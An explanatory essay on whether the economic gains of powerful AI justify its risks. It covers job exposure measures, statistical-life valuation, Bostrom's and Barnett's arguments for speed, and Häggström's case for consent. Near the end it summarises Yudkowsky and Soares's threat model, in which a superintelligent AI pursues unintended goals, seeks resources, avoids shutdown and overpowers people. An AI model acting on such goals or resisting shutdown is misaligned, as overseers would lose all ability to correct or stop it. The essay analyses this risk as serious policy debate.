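# Economic Gains, Job Losses and the Decision to Develop Powerful AI

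## What is being weighed, and who decides

Powerful AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human experts at most cognitive work, from writing software to planning laboratory experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies are trying to build it. People who favour the effort expect faster economic growth and better medicine. Powerful AI could also put many people out of work or cause a catastrophe, a risk that worries people inside the industry as well as outside it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its first public share sale, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Whether the economic gain justifies that risk depends a good deal on what counts as a gain and who decides that.

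### Whether, how fast, and on what terms

People arguing about powerful AI often conflate three decisions: whether to build it, how fast to build it, and under what conditions. The same evidence can matter a great deal for one decision and hardly at all for another. Suppose powerful AI would eventually raise a country's income by half. Never building it would forfeit that entire gain, while building it five years later would forfeit five years of the gain and the lives that earlier medicine would have saved. A large estimate of the eventual benefit is therefore a strong argument against abandoning the technology but a much weaker one against waiting, unless waiting brings its own dangers, such as a less careful rival building it first.

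Public statements are easier to understand when the three decisions are kept separate. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said that AI development needs to slow down, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Their statement was about speed, and all three continued building AI. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with their own badges and laptops, which is a condition a company could meet at any speed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

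### What "economic benefit" can mean

Company revenue, the narrowest meaning of "economic gains", is what customers pay an AI developer, and part of it may replace what they used to pay somebody else. Gross domestic product (GDP) is wider, covering the market value of everything a country produces in a year. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen, who tracks the value of AI tools for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, points out that GDP leaves out unpaid care of children and the elderly, and that accidents and natural disasters can raise it because people spend money on repairs.

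Productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because staff get more done, or because a firm makes the same output with fewer of them. In the second case, those who leave don't benefit unless they find work as good. Workers can also become better off while productivity stays flat. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey study, found almost no correlation between the time that workers saved with AI and any increase in what they produced. An employee who finishes a report early and spends the spare half hour on more satisfying work is better off, but output figures don't measure that gain. By contrast, Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that companies oversell AI's productivity benefits when they ignore the cost of checking its work for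 errors.

Consumer surplus is the gap between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. It matters for AI because so many people use chatbots for free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month for a randomly assigned sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, compared with the roughly $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on these products in 2025. By July 2026, Nguyen's running estimate had reached $183 billion.

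The median user, with half of all users above and half below, wanted much less than the average, only about $11. If every user had valued a month of access at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that theirs is not a full welfare analysis, because it omits externalities, which are good or bad effects on people outside the transaction.

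Health and longer life may be the largest benefit, and GDP captures it badly. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) assesses regulations, it values an extra year of life at $611,000, its central figure with future years discounted at 3% (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). At that value, a cheap AI-designed drug that gave a million people one more year each would be worth $611 billion. It would add only its sales to GDP, perhaps a few hundred million dollars, and GDP might even fall if the drug kept patients out of hospital.

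### Exposure, displacement and unemployment

Many of the more alarming headlines about AI and jobs come from confusing three terms. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of the chance to get one, because AI does the work. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. *Unemployment* is the number of people who want a job and have not found one.

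Forecasters quote exposure more than any other figure, but readers rarely see the choices behind it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) follows the usual rule that a task is exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could save that much time alone, ½ if the system would need extra software or access to company data, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that depend on understanding images or video also score ½. An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

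A bookkeeper might spend half the week on tasks of the first kind, a fifth on tasks that need extra software, and the rest on tasks AI cannot speed up that much. If the tasks that need extra software get half weight, the job's exposure is 0.5 + (0.2 × ½), or 0.6. It would be 0.7 if tasks needing software that nobody has built yet got full weight, and 0.5 if they got none. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle which weight is right, yet in their index the choice determines whether they count more or fewer exposed workers than the standard benchmark from 2023. An exposure of 0.6 does not mean that six bookkeepers in ten will lose their jobs.

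The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, cites an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI. The estimate includes both jobs in which AI would complement workers and jobs in which it would replace them. The effect on employment depends partly on demand and adoption. If a service gets cheaper and customers buy much more of it, employers may need more people; otherwise they may need fewer. On adoption, researchers at Anthropic found in March 2026 that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while actual use of Claude covered 33%. They also cite an earlier attempt to identify jobs that companies could move overseas, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, employment in most of those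 jobs had grown healthily.

Displacement and unemployment also do not always occur together. A translator who loses her job to AI and takes a worse-paid one the next week is displaced but never counted as unemployed. A graduate who can't find work may return to university and no longer be counted either. In a recession, unemployment rises for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Putting numbers on danger

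Economists compare uncertain projects by *expected value*, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. To include deaths, they need a price, usually the *value of a statistical life*, which is what people will pay to cut a small risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The Congressional Research Service gives an example in *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average.

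HHS now values a statistical life at $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation updates its figure as prices and incomes rise, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $13.7 million for 2024 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The round $10 million common in economists' writing on AI is a little out of date. Other methods give very different figures. The economist Joshua Gans reports that his colleague Judy Chevalier arrived at about $750,000 by working backwards from what society spends on protection against asteroids.

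An invented example shows the effect of these prices. A country can build one of two power plants. The safe design is certain to add $5 billion to GDP over its lifetime. The risky design has a 99% chance of adding $10 billion and a 1% chance of an accident that destroys $100 billion of output and kills 100,000 people.

| | Safe plant | Risky plant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change in GDP | +$5.0 billion | +$8.9 billion |
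| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cost of those deaths at $14.1 million each | 0 | −$14.1 billion |
| Total | +$5.0 billion | −$5.2 billion |

An official who looks only at GDP picks the risky plant. If deaths are counted, the safe plant comes out ahead at any value above $3.9 million per life, and the whole HHS range is above that. (The table counts a little of the harm twice, because some of the lost output is work that the dead would have done. Even without any lost output, the risky plant comes out at minus $4.2 billion.) At Chevalier's $750,000 per life, the risky plant comes out ahead. The mistake of leaving deaths out also occurs in practice. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped counting the value of lives saved when it assesses air pollution rules, after earlier using about $11.7 million per person.

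The corrected table still does not show who bears the loss. The totals would be the same even if the profits went to investors in the capital and all the deaths occurred in the district around the plant. The compensation test, a standard rule in economics, requires only that the winners could repay the losers and still gain, but nobody can repay people who have died.

It also treats a disaster that a country survives the same as one that kills everyone in it. Suppose the country has ten million people, and replace the 1% chance of 100,000 deaths with a 0.01% chance that everyone dies. Expected deaths are still 1,000, and their cost is still $14.1 billion. But after the first accident the survivors can change the design and have children, while the second leaves no survivors. Dangers of the second kind, in which humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future, are called *existential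 risks*.

Extending the value of a statistical life to such a case is doubtful anyway. Someone who pays $141 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk has not agreed to die for $14.1 million, let alone set a price on everyone else's life. There is also no accident record for AI from which to estimate a probability. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that is one man's judgement.

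### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a company owns the risky plant. It keeps $3 billion of the $10 billion gain if all goes well, and it loses its entire worth, say $4 billion, if there is an accident. Its expected profit is (0.99 × $3 billion) − (0.01 × $4 billion), or about $2.9 billion, so it builds. The company's arithmetic is correct, but a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so other people bear the rest of the loss. Economists call the firm's share of the loss the private cost and the full amount the social cost.

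Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap in AI development. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers collect the gains from frontier models but do not factor the cost of catastrophic risk into their decisions about releasing or scaling them. Insurance would normally close some of the gap, because a dangerous firm pays higher premiums. But Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that perhaps even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not cover a catastrophic AI incident.

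Firms miss much of the benefit too, as the chatbot figures suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the late twentieth century. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses can therefore be too slow as well as too reckless. People disagree about which error is larger for powerful AI, and they cannot tell from a company's profits.

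Competition adds to the pressure to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two racing developers, each comparing going first with letting the other go first. If a catastrophe would ruin both equally, whoever caused it, the harm counts the same against either option and doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. In the model, a financial penalty that falls only on the firm that deploys an unsafe system restores some caution, and a bigger penalty makes firms wait longer. This remedy is limited in the worst cases, because a court can't collect more than a firm owns, or anything after human extinction.

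Anthropic is a partial exception, at least on paper, because as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the benefit of the broader public. Chakravorti doubts that this duty has had much effect on its disclosures. He notes that the company devotes 69,800 words of its prospectus to what could go wrong for investors, and proposes a separate statement of the risks to everyone else. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the same document that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and that its founders will largely control it for as long as they stay. Even conscientious founders may choose differently from the public. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has modelled growth against extinction risk, suggested in *At what point do we decide AI’s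 risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article on his work, that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

Governments are supposed to weigh the harms that companies leave out, but each government answers to its own citizens and watches its rivals. Bengio and colleagues observe that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its developers if it thinks others will not do the same. Huamani and Chan describe the White House as unwilling to lose its lead over China, which is one reason a slowdown has been hard to arrange. The public has little say in these decisions, though it bears much of the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. They assigned primary responsibility for most risks to AI developers and to governments and other standard-setters, and placed the public among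 the most vulnerable groups. The study compares this with aviation and nuclear power, where passengers and neighbours depend on engineers and regulators, but adds that comparable safeguards for AI are still new or missing.

People who disagree about developing powerful AI fall roughly into four camps. Some want to move fast, because delay would deprive people alive today of the longer and richer lives that AI could give them. Others hold that no economic gain can justify risking everyone's life, and that nobody should build powerful AI while the risk of catastrophe remains serious. A third group would build it but limit how fast the most capable systems advance, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The fourth puts workers and institutions first, and would judge AI by who gains from it, who loses, and whether ordinary people have a say in how employers and governments use it.

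## The case for moving fast for people alive today

People who want powerful AI soon tend to think first of those who would die before it arrives. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) expects powerful AI to bring billions of living people faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He thinks those benefits largely justify speeding it up. He argues against longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh most in today's choices. They often rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than saving billions of lives now, because so many people could live later.

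### Setting the far future aside

Barnett doubts that anyone can predict the far future well enough to act on it. Housing policy researchers have plenty of data and still disagree about a policy's effects over twenty or thirty years. Nobody would accept a devastating war because somebody had calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

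Barnett also thinks the 2003 argument fits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a barren planet, whereas AI systems that did so would presumably keep running and might build their own civilisation. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive but would lack the moral weight of an empty universe. He therefore weighs the risk to those lives against the billions of lives that AI could lengthen and improve, and adds that an AI capable enough to kill everyone would also be capable enough to cure ageing.

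David Denkenberger, commenting on the article, replied that this argument works only if a universe run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. Barnett answered that people may well lose control later anyway, in which case preventing a takeover would delay that loss only briefly by cosmic standards. Denkenberger countered that even a small chance of keeping control permanently means the stakes are still enormous. Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that a pandemic engineered with AI's help could kill everyone before AI systems could keep the power stations running, and then nothing would replace humanity.

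Barnett does give extinction some weight. He would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that lowered it by one point, because by his estimate nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. The figure is closer to 620 million, since about 170,000 people die each day worldwide. Both of his conclusions still hold with the lower figure. One percentage point of extinction risk, applied to eight billion people, is 80 million expected deaths, and a year of ordinary deaths is 62 million. On a plain count of expected lives, a year's delay saves more than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. The threshold is lower if AI would have saved only some of the people who died that year.

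So a great deal depends on how much a year of delay would improve safety. Barnett thinks it would help very little. He considers extinction by AI very unlikely, and he argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. In January 2026 he wrote that he saw no evidence that the good behaviour of current models was an elaborate deception. But in all his historical examples, plenty of people survived the accidents and could fix the problems. A commenter called titotal also observed that if people make a technology safe by getting used to it, they will find that harder when it changes very quickly. This is a difficulty for Barnett, who wants to accelerate AI development.

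### Bostrom's patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a series of models around the same concern for living people. He deliberately defines superintelligence loosely, as AI far more capable than all humans. He adopts a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. His earlier work mostly gave full weight to future generations.

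Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the case of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She may die on the table, but without surgery the disease will kill her before long. (A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, an objection that Olle Häggström presses.)

The first model has only two options, to build at once or never to build. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If all goes well, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%. A person who faced that risk every year would live for 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately.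 Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. This limit is the model's *risk cutoff*, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which building is still better than not building.

A smaller medical gain lowers the cutoff considerably. If ageing proved hard to treat and success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, which puts the cutoff at about 33%. At a risk of 25%, people could expect 45 years instead of 40; at 40%, they could expect only 36. Bostrom also allows for later years to be better. If they were twice as good, the cutoff would rise from 33% to 67%.

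The case rests on longer life, and economic growth can help only by making each year better. Suppose AI made everybody's life 10% better without lengthening it. The condition becomes (1 − x) × 1.1 × 40 > 40, and the cutoff falls to about 9%. By the same reasoning, doubling the quality of life would justify a risk of up to 50%, but doubling a comfortable person's income is unlikely to make her life twice as good. Charles Jones, using a quite different model, also finds that people should tolerate far more risk once AI lowers mortality.

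### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, safety researchers reduce the risk of launching powerful AI by a fixed fraction every year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting a year therefore makes the launch safer, but it gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying before they can have the long life AI could bring. The best time to launch is when the expected loss from waiting longer equals the expected gain from more safety work.

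His formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of about 19%. If they halve it every year, each year of waiting removes much more of the risk, and the launch point is about 3%.

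The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* turn this into delays, some of which are:

| Fall in risk each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
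| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make the most sense when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains them little.

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The first is discounting, or counting a year of life for less the further off it is. At 3% a year, a rate economists treat as ordinary, 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years to about 18. The cutoff in the build-or-never model then drops from 97% to 44%. If life after launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises back to 72%. The last complication is that most people value their next ten years more than ten years added to the end of a very long life, so few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

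The best delay varies less between versions of the model than the cutoff does. If the risk starts at 20% and researchers cut it by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months in the basic model and 2.6 years with discounting. It drops to zero if later life is twice as good, and rises to 1.1 years if extra years also lose value. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delays in the same four cases are 9.4, 11.3, 6.7 and 8.4 years. In the last case the risk at launch is still 20.6%, so the plan that is optimal in the model has about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

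The assumption of a constant 2.5% death rate matters more than any of these refinements. It gives the right average lifetime but puts the deaths too early. It implies that 200 million of the world's eight billion people will die in the coming year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies 62 million, or about 0.8%. Using 0.8% in his formula lengthens the delay from 8 months to about eleven years, or perhaps ten, since today's population will die faster as it ages. The 97% cutoff doesn't change, because it depends only on how long people live in total. The case for building superintelligence eventually is therefore much more robust than the case for building it within months.

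### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work may also proceed at an uneven pace. Until the most capable systems exist, researchers have to practise on weaker ones. Once the most capable systems arrive, researchers can probe them and use them to work on safety problems. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing before launch, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at 70% a year for almost four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best pause before launch is about 4 months if the initial risk was 5%, 9 months if it was 20%, and 1.3 years if it was 50%. If planners could also speed up the first five years, the best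 plan with an initial risk of 20% would be to skip those years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years.

Safety tests make the pause more valuable, because people can launch early if a system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In the same scenario, with planners who begin with no idea which of seven risk levels they face, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

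The best date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer gains from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so a planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off will want to move sooner. The planner will want to move later if a life is complete at about 70, since the old would then gain little from a launch and the young could lose most of their allotted years. Bostrom rejects that idea and suspects that people find it plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Yet even among hospital patients over 80, a study he cites found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

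All of this assumes that a planner can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a real pause may go wrong. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. Work may move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A short moratorium may also become a permanent ban. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his models favour. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

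### What readers objected to

The forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was long and often hostile. Jan Kulveit objected that the models count years of healthy life and leave out most of what people care about, such as their children's happiness, the world carrying on and, for many, living in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as possibly one part of a more complicated ethics, rather than the whole truth, and thinks philosophers should work out what each part implies. He said that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that AI might explain the world to people better than anyone does now. He said the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write.

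That last reply is a significant concession, because choosing a person-affecting view settles much of the answer in advance. Another commenter complained that the paper's most quotable lines, including the comparison with surgery, leave out this qualification. He also asked what the same reasoning would have implied for earlier generations, who were also all going to die and could have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they serve living citizens than as if they serve all possible future people equally, and pointed to how little they spend on nuclear waste compared with comforts for the current population. The commenter agreed that people care less about future generations, but thought this was very different from not caring whether there are any.

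To test how much a modest concern for descendants would matter, a reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,008 years, down from 1,120. If they were willing to give up half, the delay was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. The enormous gain in lifespan that the model assumes makes haste attractive, but it also means that anyone who cares slightly about later generations can accept a longer delay and still expect a very long life.

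The same reader tested the 97% figure with a scenario in which 97% of humanity is killed for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance of killing everyone. Yet almost everybody would find it monstrous, even though the survivors could at least have children. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the level of risk up to which life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the expected outcomes are the same.

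Other readers doubted the medical benefits. One questioned whether everyone would get the longer life, since the rich might keep it to themselves; if only a few thousand billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would barely rise above 40. Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He also pointed out that his fuller models do not always favour an immediate launch, even if people would live for a billion years afterwards.

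Charlie Guthmann raised a similar doubt about speed with Barnett, pointing out that new drugs need at least seven years or so to win approval, so even very capable AI in 2030 would have little effect on the medicines people take until the early 2040s. But in Bostrom's model, if the benefits came fifteen years after launch, about two-thirds of people alive today would still be alive to enjoy them, and his cutoff would fall only from 97% to about 96%.

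The case for moving fast would be much weaker if people could get the medicine without superintelligence. Guy Raveh suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down the general-purpose models that worry people most. Barnett thinks specialised tools alone would not be enough. He argues that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the machines needed other industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. In his view, the general-purpose systems that could build such industries are useful and dangerous for the same reason. Bostrom is more open to the possibility of getting the medicine without superintelligence. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without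 it, waiting 50 years might make sense, since most of them would still be alive. But he treats this as a variation on his main model and never estimates how likely it is.

### Can faster growth make people safer?

Barnett and Bostrom reach their conclusions without counting distant generations. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that someone who cares mainly about those generations may want speed too. Suppose some existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, carry a yearly risk of existential catastrophe. Adding up that risk over all future years gives a total, X, and the probability that humanity survives for good is e^(−X). If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. If the risk eventually falls towards zero, faster progress reduces X because humanity spends fewer years at each dangerous stage.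 Stopping at a dangerous stage is the worst choice, because the same risk then recurs every year for ever.

The risk might fall as society grows richer. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies for the income, but as its wealth grows, an extra dollar matters less and survival matters more. It then spends more on precautions, so the yearly risk rises for a time and then declines. In an illustration from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk today is 0.1% a year and humanity's chance of surviving for good is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path of technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-off risk of about 1.1% from the jump itself would cancel the gain.

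The result depends on several conditions:

- The value of an extra dollar has to fall quickly as people get richer. Economists write this *curvature of utility* as γ, and in the model humanity has a chance of surviving for good only if γ is above 1. The illustration uses 1.5.
- A society must be able to lower its risk by spending the proceeds of new technology on safety, without consuming less than before.
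- Governments have to make reasonably good use of that option.
- The acceleration has to be balanced, so that protective technologies arrive sooner along with dangerous ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology develops faster while safety measures still arrive on their original schedule, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. A race to build more capable AI could easily follow this pattern.

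The risk from AI also looks more like the risk of introducing a technology than the risk of living with one. If each new technology is an experiment with its own chance of disaster, going faster only brings the experiments forward and leaves the total risk unchanged. If running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one by one, faster growth adds to the risk, according to a passage from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised paper (2025) reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Even then, the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technology carries some risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives little support for pushing AI ahead of everything else.

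A commenter in the forum thread *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might still be better if the risk today is low and the peak ahead is very high. He also saw no need to choose, since a society could spend more on safety without changing its growth rate. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model tied risk to how much people consume, when the gravest dangers probably come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made risk depend directly on technology, and believe this answers his objection. Their approach has a further limit when applied to AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes it as one for an economy with humans still in charge, and a richer society can buy more safety only while people control its spending.

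## The case that economic gain cannot license the gamble

Many people who expect great benefits from superintelligence still think nobody should build it yet. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined others in calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill in the US Congress, quotes their statement.

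The case for such a ban has four premises: the risk of catastrophe is large, nobody could reverse the loss, the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, and most of the benefits could come later or from less dangerous AI. If all four are true, a bigger economic gain hardly changes the conclusion, because waiting only postpones most of the gain, while a catastrophe would be permanent.

### The taxi driver's offer

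In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with the choice Sam Altman faced in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.

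Häggström sees three differences between the driver's gamble and Altman's. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model. The stakes in AI are far greater on both sides, because the product is useful to many millions of people but puts eight billion lives at risk. The driver also asked permission, which Altman has not done. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be even more careful than the driver.

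The difference in stakes does not clearly support him, because both the benefits and the harms are larger. The driver's jump would also fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since a 1% chance of four deaths costs $564,000 at the $14.1 million that HHS puts on a life, which is too much to save five minutes. Jumping might be right if one passenger were bleeding badly and the hospital were across the water, and Bostrom's surgery comparison makes much the same point. But the other passengers would still expect the driver to ask them, and they would want to know whether there was another bridge.

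Häggström accepts that the risk can never be zero, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average. He gives that figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because theorists disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a number for himself, but says his limit is far below the current risk, which he puts at 10% or more. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

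The case does not depend on distant generations. Bostrom once conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, and counting them would raise the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Häggström has some sympathy for counting them, but he considers it an impractical detour when AI threatens people who are alive now. Barnett's doubts about predicting the far future therefore do little to weaken this version of the case. The loss would be irreversible even for someone who cares only about the present population, because there would be no survivors to correct the mistake. Delay also does permanent harm, since some people will die of diseases that AI might have cured, but a society that waits can still decide to develop AI later.

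### Whose permission

In medicine, informed consent gives each patient the right to refuse. Häggström concedes that giving eight billion people that right would in effect prohibit any project that affects many of them and halt technological progress. He asks instead for collective, democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom and Amodei, he sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population". He objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He also guesses that most people would reject as absurd an offer of a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

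No institution could hold a worldwide vote, so in practice national governments would have to meet the demand for consent, and the United States matters most because the leading companies are there. Majority consent also leaves some people with an outcome they rejected, since people who voted no would still be exposed to the risk if the vote passed, and a seriously ill person could miss out on a cure if it failed. A vote would at least take the decision away from a few executives, but it would not make the technology safer.

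### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the danger is much greater than Häggström does. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, not by writing its goals line by line. Many different goals could produce that behaviour, so a superintelligent system would probably end up with a goal its makers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being shut down. They conclude that the system would come into conflict with people and win. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they could not learn from this one because it would kill everyone.

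Amodei is sceptical of this style of argument. In a passage that Häggström quotes, he says that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong and how hard it is to predict AI behaviour from first principles. Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds to expect a better outcome, he owes it to the public to share them. Amodei's point counts against near-certainty of catastrophe, such as Yudkowsky's estimate, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists as above 95%. But if AI behaviour is that hard to predict, nobody can be confident that it will be benign. The argument for a ban does not require near-certainty, only a risk too large to impose on people who have not agreed to it.

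### How large the risk is

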